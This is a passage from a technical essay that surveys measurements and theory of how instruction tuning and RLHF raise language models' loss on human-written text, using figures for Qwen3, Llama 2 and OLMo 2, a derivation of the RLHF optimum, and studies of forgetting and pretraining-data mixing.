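Llama 2's 13B model, with nearly twice as many parameters as the smaller model, improved predictions by 0.12 nats per word, while tuning the smaller model worsened them by about three times as much. For OLMo 2, the loss from tuning was a little over twice the gain from moving to the 13B model. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, the losses from tuning are 0.27 nats per token for Llama 2 and 0.20 for OLMo 2.

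Some of the rise in perplexity may reflect weaker recall of training text, because OLMo's developers trained it on Dolma and Llama 2 has probably seen many of the same books and web pages. Tjuatja and Neubig also report only averages across all six sources, so we can't tell whether tuning did more harm on books than on code.

Researchers who study quantization have produced some of the best figures for newer models, more or less by accident. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. To show how much damage this does, researchers first have to measure the perplexity of the uncompressed model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, did so for both the base and the tuned versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They used WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and 256 samples from C4, in windows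 of 2,048 tokens. They don't mention a chat template. The loss gaps below, in nats per token, follow from their perplexities:

| Parameters | WikiText-2: base | WikiText-2: tuned | Loss gap | C4: base | C4: tuned | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12.7 | 20.9 | 0.50 | 17.1 | 25.4 | 0.40 |
| 1.7 billion | 9.39 | 16.7 | 0.58 | 13.4 | 19.2 | 0.36 |
| 4 billion | 7.90 | 13.7 | 0.55 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 0.36 |
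| 8 billion | 6.99 | 9.71 | 0.33 | 10.4 | 13.3 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | 6.38 | 8.64 | 0.30 | 9.68 | 12.0 | 0.21 |

These increases are large enough that the tuned 8B model predicts Wikipedia slightly worse than the 1.7B base model does, and C4 about equally well. Zheng and colleagues also tested a tuned model with 32 billion parameters, for which they had no base version. Its perplexity was 7.61 on WikiText-2 and 10.8 on C4, between those of the 4B and 8B base models on both. For comparison, quantizing the 8B base model from 16 bits per parameter to 4 with GPTQ raised its WikiText-2 perplexity from 6.99 to 7.63, an increase of 0.09 nats. The increase from tuning was almost four times as large in nats.

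The tuned 8B model's figures have some independent support. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports perplexities of 9.73 and 13.55 for the same model, compared with 9.71 and 13.3 here. The C4 figures differ by about 0.02 nats, so small differences between gaps in the table mean little.

Tuning raised perplexity more in the three smaller models than in the two larger ones. Larger models may withstand tuning better, but the increase doesn't shrink steadily with size (on WikiText-2 it is largest at 1.7 billion parameters), and one family of models is weak evidence. Alibaba may also have tuned the sizes differently.

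The gap is wider on Wikipedia than on web pages at every size, although the 8B model's perplexity rose by slightly fewer points on WikiText-2 (2.7) than on C4 (2.9). The wider gap could reflect weaker recall of memorized articles rather than anything about encyclopedic writing, because WikiText-2 is an old public dataset and Wikipedia is a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora. The agreement between the five sizes doesn't rule this out, because all five were tested on the same articles. Testing the models on Wikipedia articles written after their training data ended would show whether recall explains the wider gap.

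### People's turns in conversation

Conversation produces much larger gaps, and much larger differences between models. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, wanted to know which models best imitate human speakers. They gave each model the earlier part of a conversation and scored the turn that the person really wrote next. Their five collections were discussion threads from Reddit, two sets of messages to chatbots (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), conversations in which people look for restaurants and sights (MultiWOZ), and conversations in which they plan a trip (DialOp). The loss gaps, in nats per token, are again calculated from the perplexities:

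| Collection | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 1.87 |
| WildChat | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 1.24 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.66 | 0.04 | 1.37 | 2.66 |
| DialOp | 0.64 | 0.12 | 1.54 | 2.49 |

The tuned model has higher perplexity than its base model in every comparison, including those for two smaller Qwen models that Kang and colleagues tested, but the size of the increase varies widely. On MultiWOZ, Mistral's perplexity rose from 4.90 to 5.09 and Qwen3's from 5.04 to 72.2. The two base models predicted these conversations almost equally well, so the difference must come from the tuning or from the way the tuned models received the text. A single estimate of the increase, such as 40%, would be badly wrong for both models.

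The kind of conversation doesn't predict the gap well either. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat both contain messages to chatbots, but Qwen2.5's gap is three times as large on LMSYS-Chat.

One exchange from LMSYS-Chat gives an idea of what the tuned models predict poorly. After a chatbot introduced itself, the user typed "do you know llama.cpp?", referring to a program for running language models. When Kang and colleagues had the tuned Mistral model write this turn, it politely greeted the assistant and asked what the assistant could do. Real users skip the greeting, misspell words and change the subject without warning.

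But these gaps don't measure tuning alone, because the two kinds of models received different inputs. The base model read a plain transcript that ended with the label of the next speaker. The tuned model read an instruction, in its chat format, to continue the conversation as the user and write nothing else. Giving each model a format that suits it is reasonable for simulating people, but part of the gap could come from the instruction. Qwen3 14B is in both sets of measurements, with gaps of 0.21 and 0.30 on raw documents and 0.53 to 2.66 on these conversations. Both the text and the format differ between the two sets, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

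The format could greatly increase the measured loss through a single token. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, so it may give a high probability to starting every reply that way and almost none to the first token of a human message in the same place. Suppose that token adds 20 nats of loss and the rest of the message adds none. The gap would be 2 nats per token for a ten-token message, but 0.1 for a 200-token message. This effect could explain part of Qwen3's huge gap on MultiWOZ, where people write short turns. Kang and colleagues report only averages over all tokens, so we can't tell from their results whether it does. A tester could quickly check by excluding the first token of each turn from the score.

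Kang and colleagues also used samples of different sizes, with 1,024 turns each from Reddit and the two chatbot collections, 807 from MultiWOZ and only 306 from DialOp. They give no confidence intervals for the perplexities. Gaps of 1 or 2 nats are unlikely to be noise, but Mistral's gap of 0.04 might be.

Most kinds of writing still have no separate perplexity figure. Li and colleagues charted results for news, but none of these studies reports a separate number for fiction, private letters or computer code, or for any language other than English.

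### Which words become harder to predict

The average gap for a collection doesn't show where in the text the loss occurs. Tjuatja and Neubig developed the BehaviorBox method to find groups of similar words on which one model does clearly better than another, without choosing the groups in advance.

The method first turns every word in the corpus into a list of 770 numbers. A separate language model, Longformer, supplies 768 of them, which represent the word's meaning and its use in that passage. The last two are the probabilities that the two models being compared gave to the word. These two would otherwise have little effect among so many numbers, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up until they make up 70% of the list's total magnitude.

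They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list by adding up a few of 3,000 items, called features. On average, about 50 features are active for each word. Words that strongly activate the same feature tend to be similar in use, and the same model tends to predict them better. For example, one feature might respond to exclamation marks that follow emotional statements and that the chat model gave more probability.

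Most features don't separate the two models, so Tjuatja and Neubig filter them. For each feature, they collect up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly. They keep the feature only if the median difference in probability between the models is above 0.1, or if the median difference in log probability is above 1 nat, meaning one model gave the word at least 2.7 times the probability the other did. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes what the words have in common and checks the description in a second pass. Tjuatja and Neubig then correct the labels by hand and throw out groups that make no sense.

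Comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version produced 26 features, of which 17 favoured the chat version. The table shows some features that favoured each model. The last column gives the better model's median advantage in nats per word.

| Words in context | Better model | Difference in probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library named as the source of a digitized book | Base | 0.95 | 6.54 |
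| Double commas between entries in a parish register | Base | 0.73 | 2.54 |
| Words for location or movement in stories | Base | 0.23 | 2.71 |
| A tab after another tab, before dialogue | Chat | 1.00 | 10.99 |
| "Were" in hypothetical statements, usually after "if you" | Chat | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Exclamation mark after an emotional statement | Chat | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| "Must" expressing a duty or need | Chat | 0.13 | 0.18 |

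The base model's strengths are narrow. Eight of its nine features concern either notices crediting a library or archive for a digitized book or the double commas in parish registers, and several are near-duplicates. These are stock formulas that a model predicts well if they appear often in its training data. On the library names, the base model's typical advantage of 6.54 nats means it gave the right word almost 700 times the probability that the chat model did. The chat model had apparently stopped predicting this formula, which the base model had nearly memorized.

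The chat model's features cover more ordinary English, such as forms of address in dialogue, superlatives with "most", and "who" introducing a clause about a person. Its advantage is small on 14 of the 17 features, with a median of less than three quarters of a nat on each. The other three features concern tabs and a separator in web addresses, and its advantages on these are 4.5 nats or more.

In Llama 2, most of the features favoured the chat version. In OLMo 2, only nine features separated the base model from its DPO version, and seven favoured the base model. The seven included "said" after a line of dialogue, the word "genus" in descriptions of certain fish, and words about obstacles or influence. The DPO version was better at completing two set phrases, "so much the" followed by a comparative and "have a word with". In both families, tuning seems to have helped with common conversational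 phrases, which fits the models' intended use.

Even for Llama 2, the exact count is unreliable. Tjuatja and Neubig got partly different features when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. The method also groups words partly by the probabilities it is meant to compare, so a feature may collect cases in which the chat model happened to do well and leave out similar cases in which it didn't. To test the claim about "were", one would find every "if you were" in new documents and average the gap over them.

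### How a model can win on most patterns and still lose on average

A model can be better on 17 of 26 patterns and still have a perplexity 41% higher, because perplexity is based on an average over words. BehaviorBox counts each pattern equally, whether it occurs 50 times in the corpus or 50,000.

The 26 features are based on at most 50 words each, so on no more than 1,300 examples from a corpus of 80 million words. Over the whole corpus, a gap of 0.34 nats per word adds up to more than 27 million nats. If the base model had been 10 nats better on every one of the 1,300 examples, those examples would account for 13,000 nats, less than 0.05% of the total. The patterns also occur elsewhere in the corpus, so their real share is larger, but the list of features isn't enough to work out how much larger.

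Losses can also be too small or too scattered to form a pattern. Suppose the chat model gives slightly less probability than the base model to most nouns, because it puts more probability on more typical continuations. If the nouns have nothing else in common and each difference is below the threshold, BehaviorBox would find no feature, even though perplexity would rise. Tjuatja and Neubig similarly conclude from their comparisons that a difference in perplexity can come from noisy, incoherent differences between two models, and that models with almost equal perplexity can still differ in many clear ways.

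The following invented cases both produce Llama 2's gap of 0.344 nats per word over 1,000 words:

| | Words on which the tuned model is better | Words on which it is worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses spread widely | 300 words, 0.3 nats each | 700 words, 0.62 nats each | +344 nats |
| Losses concentrated | 950 words, 0.05 nats each | 50 words, 7.83 nats each | +344 nats |

In the second case, the tuned model predicts 95% of the words better than its parent does, yet its perplexity is higher than the parent's by the same amount as in the first case. The two models would be quite different to use, because the first predicts slightly worse than its parent nearly everywhere, while the second predicts well except on words to which it gives almost no probability.

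None of these studies reports which case is closer to the truth. Anyone who has both models' log probabilities can find out by sorting the tokens by the difference in log probability. Two numbers are already informative: the share of tokens on which the tuned model did better, and the share of the total gap that comes from the worst 1% of tokens. The worst 1% of words contribute about 2% of the gap in the first case above and 23% in the second.

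### From the beginning of a document to the end

The loss gap could also depend on how much text the model has already processed. Given a raw newspaper article, a tuned model might at first assign high probability to the wording of a user's request and need a few sentences to adjust. The gap would then start large and shrink. It could also stay constant, or grow if tuning had damaged the model's use of distant context.

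The closest evidence comes from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trained models to write the human side of conversations with chatbots. It compared their perplexity with that of ordinary instruction-tuned models on PRISM, a collection of such conversations. The specially trained models predicted people's messages better, by the largest margin on the first turn. This suggests that instruction-tuned models have particular trouble predicting how people open a conversation.

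It doesn't give a loss gap by position, however. The comparison was with models trained specifically on people's messages, which may be unusually good at opening turns, rather than with the parent base models. The lead is also a difference in perplexity, and the same loss gap produces a larger difference when perplexity is higher. If opening messages are harder to predict than later ones, as seems likely, a constant loss gap would look largest on the first turn.

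If the gap between a tuned model and its base model depends on position in the text, a difference in length can look like a difference in genre. For example, the tuned model's loss might be higher by 0.8 nats per token over the first 50 tokens of any text and by 0.2 after that. The average gap would then be 0.5 on posts of 100 tokens and 0.215 on articles of 2,000 tokens. A tester comparing these averages would conclude that tuning had done more than twice as much damage on posts, although the gap at each position is the same for both kinds of text.

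To measure how the difference in loss changes with token position, a tester can average it separately over, say, tokens 1 to 50, 51 to 200, 201 to 1,000 and 1,001 to 2,000. Every document in the sample should have at least 2,000 tokens. Otherwise the later averages come only from long documents, and a change in the difference might reflect the kinds of text that tend to be long rather than token position.

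### Which stage of tuning adds the loss

Each gap so far is between a base model and a version tuned in several stages. OLMo 2's DPO version has a smaller gap than Llama 2 Chat, but the two models differ in base model, data and instruction tuning as well as preference training, so the comparison is no evidence that DPO raises perplexity less than RLHF does.

Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, come closer to separating the stages. They trained five small models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on three collections of text, which were simple children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia. Each of the 15 combinations of model and collection went through supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and then 250 steps of PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. They report the perplexity after each stage.

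Reinforcement learning changed perplexity very little. It moved by less than 1.5% in nine of the 15 cases. The largest rise was from 6.5 to 7.3, or 0.12 nats per token, for a 410-million-parameter model on the children's stories. This suggests that reinforcement learning adds little to the loss gap after supervised training.

There are good reasons not to apply this result to a chatbot. The supervised stage used ordinary text from the three collections, not requests and answers, so it taught the models to predict the kind of text they would be tested on. The reward model was trained on artificial pairs, each with an original text as the better example and a worse one that was cut short, had its sentences shuffled or came from a different prompt. It therefore rewarded text that resembled the original collections, whereas human raters reward helpful answers. A penalty also kept each model near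 its starting point, and 250 steps is a short training run.

Haque and colleagues are also unclear about which text they scored. In their description of the method, they say they scored text the models generated, but in the caption of a table that repeats some of the same figures, they say they scored reference text. If they scored generated text, the figures are self-perplexities and don't measure how well the models predict human writing. Even if they scored reference text, the effect of the supervised stage remains unknown, because they give no perplexity for the base models.

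The available evidence on reinforcement learning with checkable answers concerns text that models wrote. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) followed models through this kind of training and sampled 16 solutions to each test problem. As training went on, the base model's solutions became less and less probable, whether they were correct or not, and the model in training increasingly wrote solutions to which the base model assigned high probability. The training thus moved probability away from many of the base model's own ways of solving a problem. The study did not test the models on human-written text such as novels or news reports, so it doesn't show whether training changed how well they predict it.

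Apparently no one has published measurements of perplexity on human text immediately before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. No one seems to have published figures comparing the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 or OLMo 3 either, two more recent families of open models. The newest model in the comparisons above is Qwen3, from 2025, and its figures show only the combined effect of all its tuning. Outsiders can't run the test on the leading commercial models because the developers don't release the base versions.

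For open models with a published checkpoint from each stage, a tester could supply the missing figures by measuring every checkpoint's loss on the same documents. The differences between consecutive checkpoints add up exactly to the total change. If the loss is 2.00 nats per token for the base model, 2.12 after instruction tuning, 2.19 after preference tuning and 2.20 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the stages added 0.12, 0.07 and 0.01 nats. Each figure measures a stage's effect after the earlier ones, so the same reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model might have raised the loss by more or less than 0.01 nats.

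## Why tuning raises loss on human text

Tuning optimizes a model's answers to requests, but it changes parameters that the model also uses to predict novels, news and everything else. Instruction tuning usually leaves ordinary writing out of the training data, so nothing corrects the model when its predictions for that writing get worse. RLHF also moves probability toward answers with high rewards. Under simple assumptions, one can calculate exactly how much loss this adds.

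### Instruction tuning trains only on answers

For a request x and an answer with the tokens y₁ to y_n, instruction tuning usually minimizes

−Σ log q(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The training loss leaves out the request's tokens, a practice known as loss masking. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) note that a model trained this way may be unable to write a user's message. This could be one reason for the large loss gaps on people's turns in conversation.

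In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) put the request's tokens back into the loss during instruction tuning. On small datasets, the resulting models had a higher loss than ordinary instruction-tuned models on the answers they were trained on, but a lower loss on answers from a different dataset. Ordinary instruction tuning had therefore overfitted its examples. The comparison covers only answers, so it doesn't show whether the change also helps with novels or news.

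Each training step adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other text. Suppose a step makes the model more likely to start a list after a colon, because many good answers do so. In pretraining, later batches would include novels in which a colon introduces a quotation, and training on them would lower that probability again. Instruction tuning has no such batches, so the probability stays higher.

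*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes an extreme case. It treats a model as a mixture of an old component and a new one, with weights that training can adjust. If all the training examples are new, loss is lowest when the old component's weight is zero, even though that component is still in the model and still correct. Mixing old examples into the training data prevents this.

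In such a mixture, even a small share of old examples keeps the loss on documents from rising much. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 0.9 on documents and 0.1 on answers, and its training data then contains 1% documents. The best weight on documents is now 0.01, which makes every document 90 times less probable. This adds ln 90 = 4.5 nats to the total loss on each document, mostly in the first few tokens. Averaged over 2,000 tokens, the increase is about 0.002 nats per token.

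The measured gaps are far too large for this explanation alone. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a gap of 0.21 nats per token on web pages in windows of 2,048 tokens, or about 430 nats per window. To explain this gap, the weight on documents would have to fall by a factor of e^430. Marek and colleagues also have evidence that documents keep a substantial weight after tuning. They gave the tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B only a start-of-text token, and its first three samples began like a report of a medical trial, an article on the history of Cinderella, and a Python program. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from changes to the model's predictions within documents.

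### The RLHF optimum and its loss gap

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a KL penalty, whose weight is β. If r(y) is the reward for an answer y, the objective for a given request is

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / q_base(y)]

In practice, the penalty usually measures divergence from the instruction-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. The calculation here uses the base model instead, which gives the gap a tester would measure if RLHF were the only stage of tuning.

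Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, derives the best possible q. The first step is to move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (q_base(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The terms q_base(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

q_tuned(y) = q_base(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q_base(y) e^(r(y)/β)

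The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(q‖q_tuned). Z doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals q_tuned, so q_tuned maximizes the objective. q_tuned multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

The loss gap follows from taking logarithms and averaging over what people write, p(y):

loss gap = Σ p(y) [log q_base(y) − log q_tuned(y)] = log Z − (1/β) Σ p(y) r(y)

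Log Z is added to the loss on every answer because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The second term is the average amount by which the reward for human text lowers its loss. An answer becomes more probable only if its reward exceeds β log Z.

As an example, take three possible answers, a base model that matches human writing exactly, and β = 0.5:

| Answer | Human and base probability | Reward | Base probability × e^(r/β) | Tuned probability | Base loss (nats) | Tuned loss (nats) |
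|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 3.695 | 0.881 | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.072 | 1.204 | 2.638 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.048 | 1.609 | 3.043 |
| Sum or human-weighted average | 1 | 0.5 | Z = 4.195 | 1 | 1.030 | 1.464 |

The loss rises from 1.030 to 1.464 nats, an increase of 0.434. The formula gives the same increase, ln 4.195 − 0.5/0.5 = 1.434 − 1 = 0.434. The tuned model predicts the most common answer better than before, but it gains less there than it loses on B and C.

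If the base model's distribution q_base equals the distribution of human text, p, no choice of rewards can lower the loss on that text. Tuning changes the loss by KL(p‖q_tuned) − KL(p‖q_base), and the second term is then zero. The first term can't be negative and is zero only if q_tuned also equals p, so rewarding some of the answers people might write more than others raises the loss.

The KL penalty limits this damage less than one might expect, because it measures divergence in the opposite direction from the test. The next table repeats the example with different values of β:

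| β | Tuned probability of A | Penalized divergence, KL(q_tuned‖q_base) | Loss gap on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.434 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.603 | 1.325 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 4.307 |

The two columns nearly agree when tuning is weak. As β falls, the penalized divergence levels off at ln 2 = 0.693 nats, which is the divergence when the tuned model always chooses an answer that the base model chose half of the time. The loss gap keeps growing because people still write B and C, and the tuned model gives them almost no probability. The loss gap more than triples between the last two rows, but a developer who watched only the penalized divergence would see little change.

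These figures are in nats per whole answer, so the gap per token also depends on the answer's length. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02, so at the optimum each point of reward changes an answer's log-probability by 50 nats. A human answer whose reward was one point below β log Z would lose 50 nats, or 0.25 per token if it had 200 tokens. A real run can stop well short of the optimum.

More seriously, the derivation covers only answers to the requests used in training. RLHF never computes a reward for a chapter of a novel, so the objective doesn't determine how the model's predictions there change. As in instruction tuning, those predictions change only because the model uses the same parameters to produce the answers.

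### When reinforcement learning could lower the loss

A real base model doesn't match human writing exactly, so tuning could in principle correct some of its errors. The gap is negative if the average reward of human text exceeds β log Z. This threshold is never below the average reward of the base model's own text, and it rises toward the highest available reward as the penalty weight β falls. For tuning to lower the loss, human writing must therefore score better than the base model's writing, and by a wider margin when the penalty is weak.

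Suppose people choose A 70% of the time, so human text has an average reward of 0.7, while the base model still gives A a probability of 0.5. With β = 2, the threshold is 0.56, and tuning lowers the loss by 0.07 nats. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.72, and tuning raises the loss by 0.03 nats because the tuned probability of A overshoots 0.7 and reaches 0.88. The same reward can improve predictions in a short or heavily penalized run and worsen them in a longer one.

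The reward model in RLHF is trained on comparisons of assistant answers, so it is unlikely to favour ordinary prose. Other rewards could favour it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) lets a model reason before each prediction and rewards it if the prediction matches the next token of a real corpus. Even so, maximising this reward doesn't minimise the loss. A guess is correct as often as people write that token, so the average rewards for A, B and C in the original example would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and guessing A every time would give the highest average reward. If the base model already matched human text, tuning on these rewards with β = 0.5 would raise the loss by 0.03 nats.

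Many recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, among the models trained without one. For pass-or-fail rewards, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that under idealized conditions training still converges to the distribution with the smallest KL(q‖q_base) among those that always pass. If the model can represent any distribution, this is the base model's distribution with the failing answers removed and the rest scaled up. If the base model passes a quarter of the time, each passing answer becomes four times as likely, so the loss on a correct human solution falls by 1.39 nats, while the loss on a wrong one becomes infinite. Real training doesn't make the loss infinite, but a test set of ordinary human solutions contains mistakes, and these could dominate the average.

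### What governs the size of the drift

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, either by supervised tuning on fixed answers or by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs of each method. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly the same scores on six unrelated benchmarks, while supervised models that did about as well on the new task scored much lower on those benchmarks.

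The best predictor of forgetting was KL(q_start‖q_tuned), measured on requests from the new task. This divergence averages over the starting model's own answers, so it equals the rise in loss on that model's text after tuning. A held-out test measures the same rise on text written by people. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, while the size of the parameter change explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how size was measured. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

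The image experiment also made it possible to calculate which training labels would solve the new task with the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far the training data pulls the model from its starting point. Reinforcement learning usually pulls it less because it is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers the current model has just written, so it can only reinforce answers that already have a reasonable probability. A fixed dataset may contain answers the model would almost never write, and supervised tuning has to make those probable too.

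In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic game, supervised tuning raised its accuracy at the game by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 60.4 points and the average on other tasks by half a point. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons, so the penalty doesn't explain the result. Supervised tuning on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it.

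Chen and colleagues found weaker support for KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between the two was 0.52, so divergence explained 27% of the variance in forgetting. Pooling the tasks probably accounts for some of this weakness. Reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B a divergence of 34.9 nats and lowered its scores elsewhere by 0.9 points, while supervised tuning on general knowledge questions gave it a divergence of only 3.0 nats and lowered them by 14. But the relation also fails within tasks. In four of six comparisons between supervised tuning on the model's own answers and on a larger model's answers, the version with the larger divergence forgot less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise describes a model trained by reinforcement learning that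 kept more of its earlier skill than a supervised one despite a larger divergence.

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. both measured forgetting by task accuracy rather than by loss on human text. A model can keep choosing the right option on a multiple-choice test while its probabilities for ordinary prose get much worse. Both teams also started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, so their results don't cover the step from the base model to the first tuned version.

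Two other measurements come closer. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the paragraphs keep the same neighbours, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and supervised tuning 0.56. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) tracked perplexity itself in models that handle both images and text, using sentences that expressed the models' prior knowledge. Perplexity rose steadily when the models trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o. When they trained on reasoning produced during reinforcement learning, it fell for the 3-billion-parameter model and stayed low for the 7-billion one. These sentences are a narrow sample of language, but the result suggests that the advantage of on-policy data extends to loss.

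If it does, most of a chatbot's loss gap should come from instruction tuning rather than the reinforcement learning after it. The small changes that Haque and colleagues found during reinforcement learning also suggest this, although their setup was unlike a chatbot's. A long reinforcement learning run with a weak penalty could still add a lot to the gap, as the table of β values shows.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how much tuning raises loss on human text. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates in the second phase raised the English loss less but required more steps, and below a certain point, lowering the rate further didn't help. Two chatbots tuned on the same data could therefore have different loss gaps because one developer used a higher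 learning rate to finish in fewer steps.

### Adding pretraining text as a test

If the loss rises because the tuning data contains no ordinary writing, adding some should prevent most of the rise. A stronger penalty on the model's own answers should help less, because those answers aren't ordinary writing either.

Ouyang and colleagues tried both in 2022 to repair their models' drops on public benchmarks. For the pretraining text, they added this term to the objective:

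γ × average of log q(x) over pretraining text x

With γ at 20 or more, their 1.3-billion-parameter model recovered its scores on two reading comprehension benchmarks. They chose γ = 27.8 for all model sizes and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote in reinforcement learning. They then removed the pretraining term and raised β instead, with the pretrained model as the reference. Even at β = 2, 100 times the default, the scores didn't fully recover, and the reward fell significantly. Both results fit the explanation, but they concern task scores, not loss.

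Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the loss itself. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then trained them further on limited amounts of text from 12 other sources. Without any web text in the second phase, the loss on held-out web text rose throughout. They fitted the final loss with this formula:

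loss after = loss before + A × D^b / ((1 + Bp) × N)^a + E

D is the number of different tokens in the new data, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed in. The constants A, B, E, a and b depend on the source. With their values for scientific papers and 30 million new tokens, the formula gives these increases in nats per token:

| Parameters | No pretraining text | 1% pretraining text |
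|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The mixture prevents about two thirds of the increase in the small model. In the large one, more than half of the increase comes from E, which is about 0.05 or 0.06 for every source and doesn't depend on p. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with very small steps that lower the loss a little further, and restarting with larger steps undoes some of that gain even if all the new data is pretraining text. This could also explain part of a chatbot's loss gap, if its developer restarted at a higher rate.

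The mixed-in text helped most when the new data was unlike web pages. B, which measures how effective the mixed-in text is, was about 9,000 for mathematics exercises and 287 for Wikipedia. Bethune and colleagues didn't test instruction data, but the benefit might be large there too, because conversations in a chat template are also unlike most web pages.

Marek and colleagues found that the added text doesn't have to come from the original corpus. They trained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages and then on mathematics. Adding a penalty on KL(q_start‖q_tuned), computed on web text, nearly eliminated the rise in pretraining loss. The penalty worked equally well when computed on text the model had generated without a prompt. So a KL penalty can protect predictions of ordinary writing if developers compute it on similar text, whereas the usual RLHF penalty covers only answers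 to requests.

Marek and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on a language for designing computer chips. The same penalty again prevented almost all forgetting, this time measured by accuracy on three benchmarks. Training directly on another developer's pretraining text, without the penalty, caused more forgetting than adding no text. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn unfamiliar text as well as the new task. The penalty and the model's own samples are therefore better options for a developer without access to the original corpus.

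Released models have loss gaps of 0.2 nats per token or more, even though this remedy requires few extra resources. Developers have little reason to use it if they judge a chatbot only by its answers. Lambert groups the pretraining term from 2022 with techniques that developers mostly add to stabilize one setup and then abandon in the next generation of models.

### Whether acting and predicting must conflict

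Li and colleagues argue that the conflict would remain even with better tuning methods. A prompt almost never fully determines the text that should follow, so a base model makes many random choices as it writes, and any of them can go wrong. With a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each token, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Later text builds on the error, which makes further errors more likely.

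Li and colleagues then describe writing as a planning problem. Planning is useless if the next state of the world is random whatever an agent does, and an agent that can choose its next state does at least as well as one that can't. A language model's own future tokens are part of the world it has to plan around. The model can make those tokens predictable by reusing phrases that have worked before, but predicting human writing requires it to preserve uncertainty about what comes next. They conclude that a model of fixed capacity must give up some ability to plan in order to predict better, or some ability to predict in order to plan better.

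The argument explains well why a model becomes more certain about its own text. It doesn't show that the model must become worse at predicting human text, because a model's predictions depend on the context. A model can be certain when continuing its own answer and uncertain when continuing someone else's letter. Li and colleagues found this pattern in their RLHF models, which were far more certain than the base models when continuing their own text but slightly less certain when predicting human text.

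Predicting human text and answering users unavoidably conflict only when the same context has to serve both purposes. On a web page, the line after "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" might be another question, a joke or an advertisement, but a chatbot should answer. No single distribution can be best for both, and a model that always answers will have a higher loss on web pages. A chat template removes most of the ambiguity by marking when someone wants an answer.

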